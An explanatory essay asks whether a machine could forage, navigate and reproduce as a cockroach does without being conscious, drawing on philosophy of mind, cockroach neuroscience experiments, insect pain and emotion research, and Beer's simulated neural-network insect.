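# Can a machine be as intelligent as a cockroach without being conscious?

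## What the question asks and the argument it tests

The question is whether a machine could find its way about, feed itself and reproduce, as a cockroach does with a very small brain, while experiencing nothing, or whether such behaviour already brings consciousness with it. The creatures that solve problems are mostly the ones people credit with feelings, but philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about whether intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. Insects have become a test case. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, signed by a group of neuroscientists in 2012, covered mammals, birds and some other creatures, including octopuses. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, from 2024, called consciousness a realistic possibility in insects as well.

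### Three things a cockroach does

Behavioural intelligence is the ability to reach goals such as food, shelter and mates by adjusting behaviour to changing conditions. This definition leaves open whether the system has experiences. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras, 2022) uses a very different measure, "computational intelligence", which is the share of all computational problems that a system can solve. A cockroach can solve almost none of these problems, but it can find food, which a chess program that beats every human player cannot do.

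One ability the machine would need is navigation. A cockroach leaves a crack in the wall at night, crosses the floor and gets back under cover when the light comes on. To match it, a machine would have to hold a heading, distinguish shifts in its sensor readings caused by its own turning from those caused by changes in the room, and find shelter in a place nobody had mapped for it.

To feed itself, the machine would have to look for energy when its reserves ran low, find it in surroundings nobody had prepared, and abandon it when something dangerous came near. Using a charging dock that the manufacturer supplies would not be enough.

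Reproduction is harder to treat as a sign of intelligence, because oak trees reproduce too and hardly anyone calls them intelligent. Growing an egg is physiology, while finding a mate, courting it and leaving the young somewhere they can live are behaviour. To match a cockroach's reproduction fully, a machine would have to build a working copy of itself from materials it found. But a machine that could only seek out a partner and respond to it properly would already have the part that bears on intelligence.

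### What "conscious" could mean

Someone who asks whether a pet dog is conscious may be asking whether it understands anything, whether it knows that it exists, or whether it really feels lonely when it howls at the door. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates these questions with a similar example. Only the last question is about what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as the ache of a stubbed toe.

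Information is access-conscious when it is available for reasoning, report and the control of many kinds of action. A driver who notices that the fuel is low can mention it, shorten the trip or look for a petrol station. But she also makes dozens of small steering corrections that she could not describe if asked. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) points out that the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness is conceptual, and that the two may turn out to be aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

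Valence is the positive or negative value that a state or stimulus has for the system. It depends on the state of the body as well as on the stimulus. For example, a cold shower is pleasant when you are hot but unpleasant when you are already cold.

Self-awareness is the loosest of these terms. Noticing mid-sentence that you have been shouting is a clear human example, but Fitch and colleagues report little agreement about what the term requires, and some researchers use it for something as basic as feeling at all. A related but less demanding concept, the self-other model, matters more for insects. It is an internal representation that separates the agent's own body and movements from everything else. If you are sitting on a stationary train and feel yourself roll backwards when the next train pulls out, your self-other model has made a mistake.

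The question concerns phenomenal consciousness, which a cockroach could have even if it cannot report anything or think about itself. Nobody knows whether it does. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) gathers evidence on emotion, prediction, attention and sleep, but acknowledges that there is no formal certainty. If cockroaches feel nothing, the question is easy to answer, because the cockroach itself is an example of behavioural intelligence without consciousness.

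### Three senses of "can come apart"

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras hold that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers the same view as a best guess. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) disagree in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, because they hold that no system can have the functions of consciousness without the experience. Bennett's doctoral thesis (2025) says that this "links intelligence and consciousness".

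The case for separating intelligence from consciousness is weaker than it first looks. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras correctly observe that people whose disabilities keep them from solving problems that a machine can solve are still conscious. This shows that consciousness can exist without much problem-solving ability, but the cockroach question is whether intelligence can exist without consciousness. For that, they rely on examples such as a chess program that wins but, they say, is aware of nothing. The example only works for a reader who already has some other reason to think the program has no experience.

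Part of the disagreement comes from the word "can", which covers at least three different claims.

The question may be whether intelligence without experience is conceivable. The philosopher David Chalmers made this idea famous with the zombie, an imaginary being that does everything a person does, including crying out when hurt, but feels nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people if any think zombies exist, but many think they are conceivable and some think they are possible. Those who think they are possible have an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If a physical duplicate of a person could lack experience, then experience must be something beyond the physical. A zombie cockroach is even easier to picture than a zombie human, and many people probably picture one whenever they see a real cockroach, but this shows only what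 they can picture.

"Can" may instead mean that the laws of nature permit such a machine. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) distinguishes this from conceivability, noting that a world without relativity is intelligible but that this does nothing to refute Einstein. He argues that in the actual world, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. By functional organisation he means the pattern of cause and effect among the parts, including how each part's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on input from outside. Silicon chips that copied a conscious brain neuron by neuron would preserve this organisation, so he expects the copy to be conscious too.

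This principle is of limited help with a mechanical cockroach. It starts from a system that is conscious, and nobody has established that the cockroach is. It also covers only machines that copy the animal's internal organisation, while a robot might find crumbs and avoid being hit using a different organisation. Mogensen adds in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar components could realise the required organisation.

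"Can" may also be a claim about what is likely in anything that evolution or engineers produce. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that the answer differs for evolved and built things. An animal that plans has to imagine what might happen, and it does so with some of the same brain tissue that it uses to perceive. That tissue is wired to old reflexes such as fight or flight, so an imagined predator could set off a real panic unless the animal kept track of what was happening here and now, which they call "experiential awareness". An engineer can leave those reflexes out, and they conclude that a machine without them can do without the awareness, however intelligent it is.

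Their argument is neat but only partly relevant. They take no position on whether this awareness is phenomenal, so their argument doesn't rule out that a machine without it could still feel something. They also say the ability to simulate futures arose with the mammalian neocortex, some 200 million years ago, which seems to put the cockroach among the animals that never needed this awareness.

An actual unconscious machine with a cockroach's abilities would settle all of this, because anything that exists is both logically possible and consistent with natural law. The reverse inferences fail. People can conceive of things that are physically impossible, and many physically possible things are unlikely ever to evolve or be built. If every animal that ever foraged had been conscious, we would learn how foraging tends to evolve, but not whether a machine could forage without consciousness. An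 unconscious machine would be hard to recognise, however, because no instrument detects the absence of experience.

### The reply that a useful trait cannot be idle

Biologists have long objected to the idea of a zombie, a creature that behaves exactly as a conscious one does but has no experience. If zombies were possible, experience would make no difference to behaviour, and natural selection, which acts only on outward effects, could never have favoured it. Fitch and colleagues start instead from the assumption that experience has a function nothing else in the animal performs. A creature without experience would then fail at that function, and sooner or later it would behave differently from a conscious one. In their example of pain, a zombie might pull its hand off a hot stove and shout, but if the felt painfulness is what teaches an animal to avoid the stove next week, the zombie will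 burn itself again.

They admit that a defender of zombies could, with some justice, call this question-begging. The defender will say that the nervous system accounts for the learning and that one can imagine all of it happening without experience. So the reply does little to show that zombies are inconceivable. It has more force as a claim about evolved animals, because it would be strange for selection to maintain a trait that used up resources and did nothing. But a trait can also persist as a by-product of something useful. Fitch and colleagues summarise a paper in which Irina Mikhalevich presses this worry, arguing that either sensory experience or felt valence might be the adaptation and the other its side effect.

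The reply is weaker still for machines, and an analogy that Fitch and colleagues use for another purpose shows why. Feathers help birds fly, but bats and helicopters fly without them. Similarly, experience could be how animals do certain things, yet be unnecessary in a machine that does those things by other means, just as a human arm needs blood and a robot arm does not (a comparison from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Ruling this out requires an argument that there are no other means.

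### The self-other argument

The argument below is meant to supply one. It is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom states it in quite this form. Most of the material comes from *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) by Klein and Barron, a philosopher and a biologist who have argued for some years that insects are conscious.

1. A mobile animal must choose one action at a time among competing needs and targets.
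2. Choosing flexibly requires a single self-other model in which options are valued.
3. To have such a model and act on it is to be conscious in the most basic sense.

The argument's conclusion is that a machine, or anything else, that chooses flexibly among competing needs and targets, as a cockroach does, is conscious in the most basic sense.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Klein and Barron describe a foraging bee that has to choose between nectar and pollen, watch her energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home, all with one body. A machine with one body and several needs faces the same problem.

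The argument depends most on premise 2. The simplest way to choose is a fixed ranking, with danger always before thirst and thirst always before food, but Klein and Barron think this is too rigid for an animal whose needs shift with context. Adding everything up into one score can also fail. Suppose an animal scores three options for food and for safety. A crumb in the open gets 9 and 0, staying in the crack gets 0 and 9, and a crumb beside the wall gets 4 and 4. An animal that dies if either need goes unmet should take the crumb beside the wall. But no fixed weighting of the two scores selects that option, because if the weights sum to one, the better of the other two options always totals at least 4.5, and the crumb beside the wall totals 4.

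Klein and Barron conclude that the brain must work out a list of expected values for each available action, with one entry per need, and then choose an action by comparing the lists. (Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward in computer science, calls these expected values Q-values.) To get these values, the brain has to bring the senses, the state of the body and the memory of past rewards into one common framework. It must also correct what it sees for the animal's own movement, since the whole image shifts across the eye whenever the animal turns. Animals can do this with an efference copy, a copy of the motor command that lets the brain predict and discount the effects of the movement. The result is a representation of the world from the animal's point of view, which separates the animal from everything else and marks some things as attractive and others as repellent.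 Klein and Barron attribute these functions to particular structures of the insect brain.

Klein and Barron acknowledge that they don't prove premise 3. They assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is enough for consciousness, and count the likeness between the framework and experience (a point of view, things that matter) as evidence that they have picked the right structures. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits are inherited together, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. Bennett and colleagues do argue for something like premise 3. On their account, valence comes first, because staying alive is good for an organism and dying is bad. The organism then learns to sort the world by what causes good and bad, and one that can pick out the effects of its own actions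 already has a point of view. But their argument starts from living bodies shaped by natural selection, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a robot that has no stake in surviving.

### Where it can fail

Flexible choice may not need the self-other model. In the example of the crumbs, a very simple rule gives the right answer: take the option whose lower score is highest. The rule needs only two numbers for each option, and it is hard to see a self in that. Klein and Barron would say that the self-other model is needed to produce those numbers. But they allow that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning do something closely related with a different and less efficient architecture. They also say that a system that solves the problems of self-motion and action selection is conscious only if it solves them "in the right way". They doubt that room-cleaning robots qualify,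 and they call it an open empirical question whether any non-biological system does. So Klein and Barron, who supply most of the argument, stop short of its conclusion about machines. Bryson, in *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, doubts the premise for a different reason. She thinks conscious attention serves mainly to focus learning, and less to pick the next action, and that a machine strictly needs it only if it must learn and cannot learn fast enough to keep up with everything that changes around it.

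Premise 3 is the other weak point, because a machine might have the model without the experience. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this argument about machines far beyond any insect. They would have to be extremely good at modelling themselves, but the book's best guess is that they would feel nothing. In biology, *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) looks for the source of experience in the computations of the human cerebral cortex and calls the evidence for insect sentience underwhelming. An objection to premise 3 is much harder to test than one to premise 2. Engineers can look for a model inside a robot that forages well, and finding none would count against premise 2. If they do find one, nothing they can measure will show whether the robot feels anything.

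Much of the literature on insects defends only premise 3, or a version of it, rather than the whole argument. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch 2022) sets out the reasoning that Barron and Klein took from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. On this reasoning, certain mechanisms in the vertebrate midbrain model the moving animal in its surroundings and are enough for consciousness even without a cortex. A region of the insect brain called the central complex does the same job, so insects are probably conscious too. Even if all of this is correct, a robot without such a model could still cross the kitchen floor, find the crumb and feel nothing, because the reasoning doesn't show that these tasks require one.

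The argument still needs a reason to think that anything behaving this well must contain the model. In *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, the roboticists Holland and Goodman offer one by analogy with engineering. They argue that the most intelligent controllers in animals must adapt and use a model to predict, and that something in the structure of such controllers may enable a system to be conscious. They proposed starting with a simple robot in a simple environment and making the environment harder, so that the robot would have to become more intelligent. Their claim concerns the most intelligent controllers, though, and a cockroach may manage with a much cruder one.

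## The living cockroach, with and without its brain

Several parts of the nervous system control a cockroach's behaviour. The brain sits in the head above the gullet, and a second cluster of nerve cells, the subesophageal ganglion, sits just below it. From there a nerve cord runs back through three ganglia in the thorax, which control the legs, and on into the abdomen. Biologists can record from one of these parts while the cockroach walks. They can also silence the part for half an hour, or remove it, and see what the cockroach can still do.

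### Learning to avoid the dark

In the early twentieth century, most biologists thought of insects as tiny automatons, according to the Nautilus article *Charles Henry Turner's Insights Into Animal Behavior Were a Century Ahead*. Turner, an African-American zoologist who did much of his research while teaching at a high school, helped change their minds.

In 1912 he put cockroaches, which prefer darkness, in a cage with a light chamber and a dark one. An electric platform shocked them whenever they tried to enter the dark chamber. They soon learned to stay in the light, the males faster than the females. In a similar experiment the same year, Szymanski found that a cockroach needed between 16 and 118 shocks before it turned back ten times in a row. Turner's trained cockroaches still avoided the dark in a cage of a different shape, so they had learned more than the location of the shock. His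 next study, *Behavior of the common roach (Periplaneta orientalis L.) on an open maze* (Turner, 1913), found that cockroaches made fewer wrong turns with practice on raised runways without walls.

Behaviour that changes like this meets part of the definition of behavioural intelligence. Turner also discussed whether cockroaches have a will. But his experiments could not show whether the shock hurt. A cockroach would turn back at the entrance if it dreaded the dark chamber, but also if the shocks had merely strengthened or weakened some connections between its nerve cells. Chittka and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea that insects are conscious, agree with several of Turner's contemporaries that simple associative learning is not nearly enough to diagnose consciousness.

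### Cells that track a heading

Much of what biologists know about how a cockroach steers comes from Roy Ritzmann's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* (Varga, Kathman and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the laboratory released cockroaches in a large, bright arena with one dark shelter. The cockroaches seemed to wander at random, although the researchers had expected them to follow the wall until they saw the shelter and then walk straight to it. Yet they reached the shelter's location sooner and stayed there longer when the shelter was present than when it was absent. A simulation reproduced their paths quite well with a few rules based on whether the animal was touching a wall and whether it could still see the shelter.

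Ritzmann and Varga (2016), in *Cellular Basis of Head Direction and Contextual Cues in the Insect Brain*, tested whether the cockroach brain keeps track of direction, using a method from research on rats. A rat has head-direction cells, each of which fires fastest when the head points in a particular direction, so together they work like a compass. Ritzmann and Varga restrained cockroaches with their heads in line with their bodies and put fine wires into the central complex, the structures in the middle of the insect brain that help to steer. They placed each animal on a motorised platform inside a black cylinder with a single white card on the wall. The platform turned in steps of 30 degrees, and they compared how fast the cells fired during the ten seconds of stillness after each step. Each animal went round four to six times in each direction, according to Case Western Reserve University's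 *Like humans, lowly cockroach uses a GPS to get around, scientists find* (2016).

Some cells had a preferred heading as narrow as a rat's, though most responded to a broader range. When the researchers moved the card, the preferred heading of some cells moved with it, while others kept the old heading and a few acquired a second one. Some cells also stayed tuned when there was no card, or when a foil cover blinded the cockroach. Because the platform turned the cockroach, these cells' tuning could not have depended on an efference copy or on sensations from walking legs. The cockroach must have some other sense of rotation, perhaps in organs at the base of its antennae. Varga and Ritzmann also found cells whose firing depended on which way the animal had last turned.

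Varga and colleagues are careful about calling these cells a compass like the rat's. A rat's head-direction cells work in any place, whereas the cockroaches were strapped down in one cylinder. Varga and colleagues thought researchers would have to test the cells in freely moving animals and in several environments to show that the two systems do the same job.

Other cells in the central complex change their firing with the cockroach's own movements. Ritzmann's laboratory recorded from tethered cockroaches walking on the spot on a Styrofoam ball floating on air. In 35 of 54 cells, firing varied with walking speed or turning speed, and in 32 of those it changed before the movement did, by about half a second on average. Moving the ball takes more effort than walking on a floor, which may have lengthened the delay. All six cells whose firing varied only with left turns were on the left side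 of the central complex, and ten of the eleven that varied only with right turns were on the right. The researchers then passed a current through the recording wires. At eight of the ten sites where they had found cells favouring one direction, the current made the cockroach turn that way.

In the same experiment, only 3 of 56 cells responded when the cockroach tapped a rod with its own antenna, but 25 of 32 responded when the experimenters moved or brushed the antenna. This difference would be expected if the brain discounts the effects of the animal's own movements, although the two kinds of touch may also have differed in strength.

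Experiments on freely walking cockroaches gave similar results. According to Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU biologists find keys to driving a cockroach*, Joshua Martin, Ritzmann and others recorded from 27 cockroaches and found that stimulating the cells that had been active before a turn usually produced the same turn again. When a cockroach turns, the legs on the inside of the turn stop pushing backward and start reaching out and pulling. Stimulating the brain also reversed a leg reflex, switching it from the pushing pattern to the pulling one. So the central complex appears to change how the legs respond, while the ganglia in the thorax still generate the individual steps.

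Silencing the central complex shows that some steering depends on it. A cockroach on the ball normally turns with a pattern of moving stripes, which probably helps it keep its view steady. Varga and colleagues report that injecting procaine, a local anaesthetic, into the central complex weakened this response. The response returned within about half an hour as the drug wore off, and injecting salt water had no such effect. For *Electrolytic lesions within central complex neuropils of the cockroach brain*, Harley and Ritzmann permanently destroyed small parts of the structure to see how the animals dealt with obstacles. Cockroaches with these lesions made more wrong turns on a track.

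These recordings come close to showing what the self-other argument requires, an internal record of the animal's own orientation that it uses to choose a movement. Klein and Barron treat the central complex as part of the basis for insect experience. But the recordings show only that certain cells fire at certain headings and that some of them help cause turns. A ship's autopilot also holds a heading and corrects its course, and few people would call it conscious for that reason.

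### What a headless cockroach can learn

Cutting off the head removes the central complex along with the rest of the brain. A cockroach survives this for days or even weeks, because it breathes through openings along its body and its blood pressure is too low for it to bleed to death. *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking* reviews what headless insects can do. They can still make flying movements, right themselves and groom with their hind legs, but they walk badly. A mantis that has lost only one side of its brain walks in small circles towards the intact side.

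Adrian Horridge tested whether a headless insect could also learn. His experiment, published in 1962 as *Learning of Leg Position by the Ventral Nerve Cord in Headless Insects*, used cockroaches and locusts in pairs. Whenever the first animal of a pair let one of its legs hang below a certain level, both animals got a shock to the leg, so the first could avoid shocks by keeping its leg up. Its partner, the "yoked control", got the same shocks regardless of its own leg's position. After training, Horridge separated the two and let each animal's own leg position determine whether it was shocked. The animals that had been able to avoid shocks during training now received fewer than their partners. Since both had received the same number of shocks during training, Horridge concluded that the nerve cord could learn the connection between leg position and shock without a brain.

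In *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design* (1964), the psychologist Russell Church showed that yoked designs are flawed because animals differ in sensitivity. Suppose that headless cockroaches learn nothing about leg position, and that shocks simply make the leg contract and stay up, after 10 shocks in a sensitive animal and after 30 in an insensitive one. If a sensitive animal controls the shocks and its partner is insensitive, the shocks stop after 10 and the partner's leg still hangs down. If the insensitive animal is in control, both get 30 shocks and both legs go up. Both legs also go up when the two animals are equally sensitive. So the animals in control lift their legs in all four possible pairings, but their partners do so in only three. Averaged over many pairs, this difference can be mistaken for learning.

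Because of this flaw, a difference between trained headless cockroaches and their yoked partners is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, though headless cockroaches may still be able to learn. A better test would train some animals to raise the leg and others to lower it, since a general tendency for shocked legs to contract could not explain success at both.

The partners had also received the kind of shocks that produce learned helplessness. An animal that has repeatedly been shocked and could do nothing about it will often endure later shocks without trying to escape, even when it can. Horridge's partners may have done badly in the test for this reason. If so, part of the difference between the groups came from the partners' handicap rather than the other animals' learning.

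This sort of passivity looks like despair in a person, but Chittka and colleagues argue that it is not necessarily evidence of sentience, because experimenters have produced learned helplessness in rats with severed spines and in decapitated cockroaches. They add that antidepressants relieve similar states in some intact insects. Crickets that repeatedly lose fights, for instance, enter a lasting, depression-like state, and drugs that act on serotonin make them more resilient. Chittka and colleagues think it unlikely that antidepressants would have this effect in an animal whose brain was disconnected. If they are right, the brain contributes something to the intact insect's condition that the nerve cord lacks. But a drug that changes signalling in the brain could change behaviour whether or not the insect had been miserable.

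Headless learning matters less to the question about a machine than its strangeness suggests. The task involved one leg and one kind of threat, with no competing needs, and a headless cockroach can't look for food, shelter or a mate. A headless cockroach is therefore not an example of behavioural intelligence without a self-other model. But its learning does undermine the inference from "the cockroach learned to avoid the shock" to "the shock hurt". Anyone who keeps that inference has to accept that a ganglion in the thorax may feel pain, which no experiment rules out but few people believe.

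### The jewel wasp

The jewel wasp does a more delicate version of this surgery. It stings a cockroach first in the thorax, which briefly paralyses the front legs, and then in the head. The cockroach grooms itself for a while and then becomes lethargic for days. It can stand, right itself and walk, but it rarely starts walking on its own and does not run away when threatened. The wasp leads the cockroach by an antenna to a burrow and lays an egg on its body, and the larva eats the cockroach alive.

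Scientists who study the wasp sometimes call the stung cockroach a zombie. Philosophers use the word for something nearly opposite, a being that behaves normally and feels nothing. The sting makes the cockroach behave abnormally, and nobody knows what it feels.

To find where the venom acts, Haspel, Rosenberg and Libersat made wasps produce radioactive venom. They found the radioactivity in the brain and subesophageal ganglion of cockroaches those wasps had stung. *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* reports a test of whether the wasp aims for that ganglion. The experimenters gave wasps three groups of eight cockroaches. They had removed the ganglion from the first group. In the second, they had left the ganglion in place but cut the connections between the head and the thorax, so that these cockroaches moved as little as those in the first. The third group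 had a sham operation. Wasps took about five times as long to sting a cockroach whose ganglion was missing, as if they kept searching for it. Injecting either procaine or venom into the ganglion of a healthy cockroach made it walk less. In stung cockroaches, the ganglion's electrical activity fell.

The central complex is also involved. *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?* compared stung cockroaches with alert ones and ones that had gone quiet under half a petri dish. The researchers recorded from a hind-leg muscle controlled by only two excitatory nerve cells, so they could read each cell's output directly. The cell that maintains posture fired less in quiet cockroaches than in alert ones. In stung cockroaches it fired even less and lost its regular rhythm. Procaine in the central complex had an effect similar to the venom's.

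In the wasp experiments, a stung cockroach's thorax can still produce steps, but without the right signals from the head the cockroach seldom starts walking. This fits premise 1 of the self-other argument, since something has to settle which of the available actions the body performs, and in the cockroach much of that seems to happen in the head. It also mildly supports looking there for anything like a self-other model. But losing the drive to act is different from losing experience. A person with severe Parkinson's disease may be unable to take a first step and still feel a great deal, and the same could be true of a stung cockroach.

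### Eight criteria for pain

The evidence so far is mostly about how cockroaches behave. Researchers who think intact insects feel something have tried to be more systematic, mostly by studying pain. It is hard to distinguish pain from nociception, the detection of damaging stimuli, which can trigger a withdrawal reflex without any feeling.

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, reviewed the evidence for six orders of insects. They used eight criteria that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and others had drawn up for a British government report on octopuses, crabs and their relatives:

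1. The animal has nociceptors, sensory cells that respond to damaging stimuli.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. The nociceptors are connected to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own equivalents change how it responds to damage.
5. It weighs avoiding damage against other goals, such as getting food.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
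7. It learns to associate damage with other things, or learns new ways to avoid it.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

Adult cockroaches and termites, which belong to the same order, met six of the eight criteria, as did adult flies and mosquitoes. Under the framework, this is strong evidence of pain. Crabs, lobsters and their relatives had met five, and British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022. Adult bees, wasps, ants, butterflies, moths, grasshoppers and crickets met three or four, which is substantial evidence, while beetles met fewer.

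These scores partly reflect how much research there has been. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so a missing point usually means that nobody has done a convincing experiment. The scores therefore don't show that a cockroach is more likely to feel pain than a bee. They also cover whole orders, and an experiment on one cockroach species is weak evidence about termites in the same order.

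Experiments on cockroaches provide direct evidence for the third criterion. In *Nociceptive Pathway in the Cockroach Periplaneta americana*, researchers tethered the animals on oiled glass, applied damaging or harmless touches to the abdomen, and counted steps with a light sensor under a hind leg. Recordings showed that signals about the damaging touches reached the head. Removing the head greatly weakened the escape response, which means that the brain contributes to the response as well as receiving the signals.

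Headless cockroaches are a useful check on the whole list. A headless cockroach still has nociceptors, and if Horridge was right it can learn a new way to avoid a shock, so it could arguably meet the first and seventh criteria. It fails the second and third. It is harder to imagine an isolated nerve cord meeting the more demanding criteria, such as weighing damage against food, which is a reason to give them more weight than a simple count does. But someone could program a robot to make the same trade-off, so meeting that criterion isn't enough to show that an animal or a machine feels pain.

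Some observations count against insect pain. Eisemann and colleagues pointed out in *Do Insects Feel Pain?* (1984) that insects with crushed feet keep putting their full weight on them, whereas a mammal in pain would limp, and that a locust may keep feeding while a mantis eats it. One answer is that an animal's nervous system can suppress its responses to damage when something else is more urgent, as happens in soldiers who notice a wound only after a battle. This may explain the locust's behaviour if it could still benefit from the meal, but it is less convincing for an insect that walks on a crushed foot with nothing urgent to do. As evidence for pain, Chittka and colleagues cite fruit flies that became hypersensitive to previously harmless stimuli after painful ones, much as people with chronic pain do. Insects may protect some injuries and ignore others, and the criteria were not designed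 to combine evidence for and against pain.

### Optimistic bees and rolling balls

Bumblebees have provided the best-known evidence that insects might have good feelings as well as bad ones. One experiment adapted a test that animal welfare researchers use on rats, based on the idea that people in a good mood are more likely to interpret ambiguous things favourably. Bees learned that a blue target on one side of a wall held sugar water and a green one on the other side did not. They then flew quickly to blue and hesitated over green. They hesitated for an intermediate time over a turquoise target halfway between the two. But bees that had just received a surprise drop of sugar water, five thousandths of a millilitre, flew to the turquoise target faster. Bees that had suffered a simulated predator attack were more reluctant than usual about ambiguous targets.

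One objection is that the drop of sugar simply made the bees keener to feed. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is a mental state, so the objection replaces one emotional explanation with another. But "motivation" can also mean only an internal state that makes feeding more likely, which could exist without any experience. Their stronger reply is that later work compared bias, motivation and attention directly and found that an emotion-like bias explained the responses best. The effect of the sugar also depends on dopamine, a chemical involved in reward in mammals. Both findings make the bee's state look more like a mammal's mood, but they don't show whether the bee feels cheerful, because "emotion-like" describes only what the state does.

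Bees will also roll small balls for no apparent reason. In *Do Bumble Bees Play?*, Dona and colleagues (2022) let 45 bumblebees pass an area with coloured balls on the way to their food. Some returned to the balls repeatedly, and one rolled balls 117 times. The balls contained no sugar. Bees give up on an empty flower after a few visits, but Chittka and colleagues note that ball rolling increased over time. They also note that young bees did it more than older ones, as with play in mammals. In another experiment, bees learned that one colour of chamber contained balls and later preferred that colour even when the balls were gone.

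Ball rolling is hard to explain as a search for food, and the colour preference shows that it is rewarding in the sense that bees will return to whatever they associate with it. Whether they also enjoy it is an open question. Handling balls might train young bees to handle flowers, and natural selection could have built in a tendency to repeat the movements. Chittka and colleagues would answer that something can be both an instinct and a feeling, as parental love is in humans. That is a fair reply to the claim that instinct rules out feeling, but it gives no reason to think that bees enjoy rolling balls. For that, the researchers rely on the similarity to mammals, whose play most people already assume is enjoyable.

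## Simulated cockroaches, robots among cockroaches and programs that reproduce

Nobody can list everything that happens inside a bee while it rolls a ball, so some of it could be enjoyment. It is easier to list what happens inside a simulated insect, because its designers chose every part. Randall Beer, a computer scientist at Case Western Reserve University, built one at the end of the 1980s. Beer, Chiel and Sterling (1990) argued in *A Biological Perspective on Autonomous Agent Design* that artificial intelligence researchers had been wrong to model conscious human reasoning, the kind that solves an anagram, and use it even to get machines across a room. Insects can't solve anagrams, but they coped with the real world better than any machine of the time.

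The simulated insect has roughly the body of an American cockroach. In *Heterogeneous Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior*, the same three researchers call it *Periplaneta computatrix*, after the cockroach's Latin name. They wanted working behaviour, and stress that they were not trying to reproduce data on any particular animal. They borrowed circuits from whichever animals biologists understood well enough, including a sea slug.

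### How 78 neurons walk

The insect lives on a flat surface with food patches and walls that never move. It has six legs, two antennae that respond to touch and smell, a mouth with similar sensors, and no eyes. It burns energy at a fixed rate and gains a fixed amount whenever its mouth closes on food. If its energy reaches zero, the program removes it. It falls over if its centre of mass stays outside the area between its grounded feet for more than 40 milliseconds.

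Its nervous system has 78 model neurons and 156 connections. Each neuron has a voltage that rises with input and then leaks away, so several weak inputs close together can add up. A neuron doesn't fire until its voltage reaches a threshold. Its firing rate then jumps to a minimum value and rises linearly with voltage up to a maximum. Many artificial neural networks use similar units, but Beer and colleagues added two features from biology. Some neurons act as pacemakers, with internal currents that make them fire in regular bursts without any rhythmic input. Others act on the connection between two other neurons, switching it on and off or changing its strength.

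Walking follows a circuit that the biologist Pearson proposed for real cockroaches. Most of the time a leg has its foot on the ground and pushes backward, which moves the body forward. When the leg's pacemaker fires a burst, the foot lifts and the leg swings forward until the burst ends, then the foot comes down and pushes again. One sensor excites the pacemaker when the leg is far back, which brings on the next step, and another cuts the burst short when the leg is far forward. A single command neuron connects to all six legs and sets the pace.

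The pacemakers of neighbouring legs inhibit each other, so neighbours tend not to swing together. Beer and colleagues also let the back legs move through a wider angle, which slows their natural rhythm. As a result, at low speeds steps run in a wave from back to front along each side of the body. As the command neuron fires faster, the waves overlap more, until at top speed the front and back legs on one side swing together with the middle leg on the other. The whole sequence of gaits closely resembles that of real insects, though the circuit contains no list of the order in which the legs should move.

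The researchers then damaged the circuit, as biologists do with real cockroaches. Cutting the connections from the command neuron to the pacemakers had no effect on an insect that was already walking. If they made the same cut before the insect set off, it took well over a dozen steps to find a stable gait, whereas an intact insect usually needed one. When they removed the command neuron altogether, the insect still showed its full range of gaits as long as an outside force pushed it along. Feedback from the legs is therefore nearly enough to coordinate them.

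### What hunger consists of

A cockroach that has just eaten may ignore a crumb that it would have run to an hour earlier. Beer and Chiel, in *Neural Implementation of Motivated Behavior*, explain how their simulated insect does the same. An energy sensor fires strongly when the insect's energy store is full and more weakly as it empties. The sensor inhibits a feeding-arousal neuron that would otherwise fire on its own. As energy falls, the inhibition weakens and the arousal neuron starts to fire. Once it fires fast enough, it activates a search neuron, which lets the smell that the antennae were already detecting turn the insect towards the side where it is stronger.

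Biting has its own command neuron, which needs signals of both touch and taste from the mouth as well as some arousal. Biting needs less arousal than searching does, so an insect that would not go looking for food will still eat if someone puts food to its mouth. Each bite excites the arousal neuron, which speeds up the biting and so excites the neuron further. As the energy store fills, the energy sensor eventually brings arousal back down. In tests, no insect with more than about 80 per cent of its full energy would bite. All those that started eating continued until they were about 99 per cent full, however hungry they had been at the start.

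Beer and Chiel concluded that hunger in this network was the changing interaction between the energy sensor and the arousal neuron; no single neuron represents it. When they plotted the activity of one against the other, the same level of energy could go with very different levels of arousal, depending on whether the insect had begun to eat.

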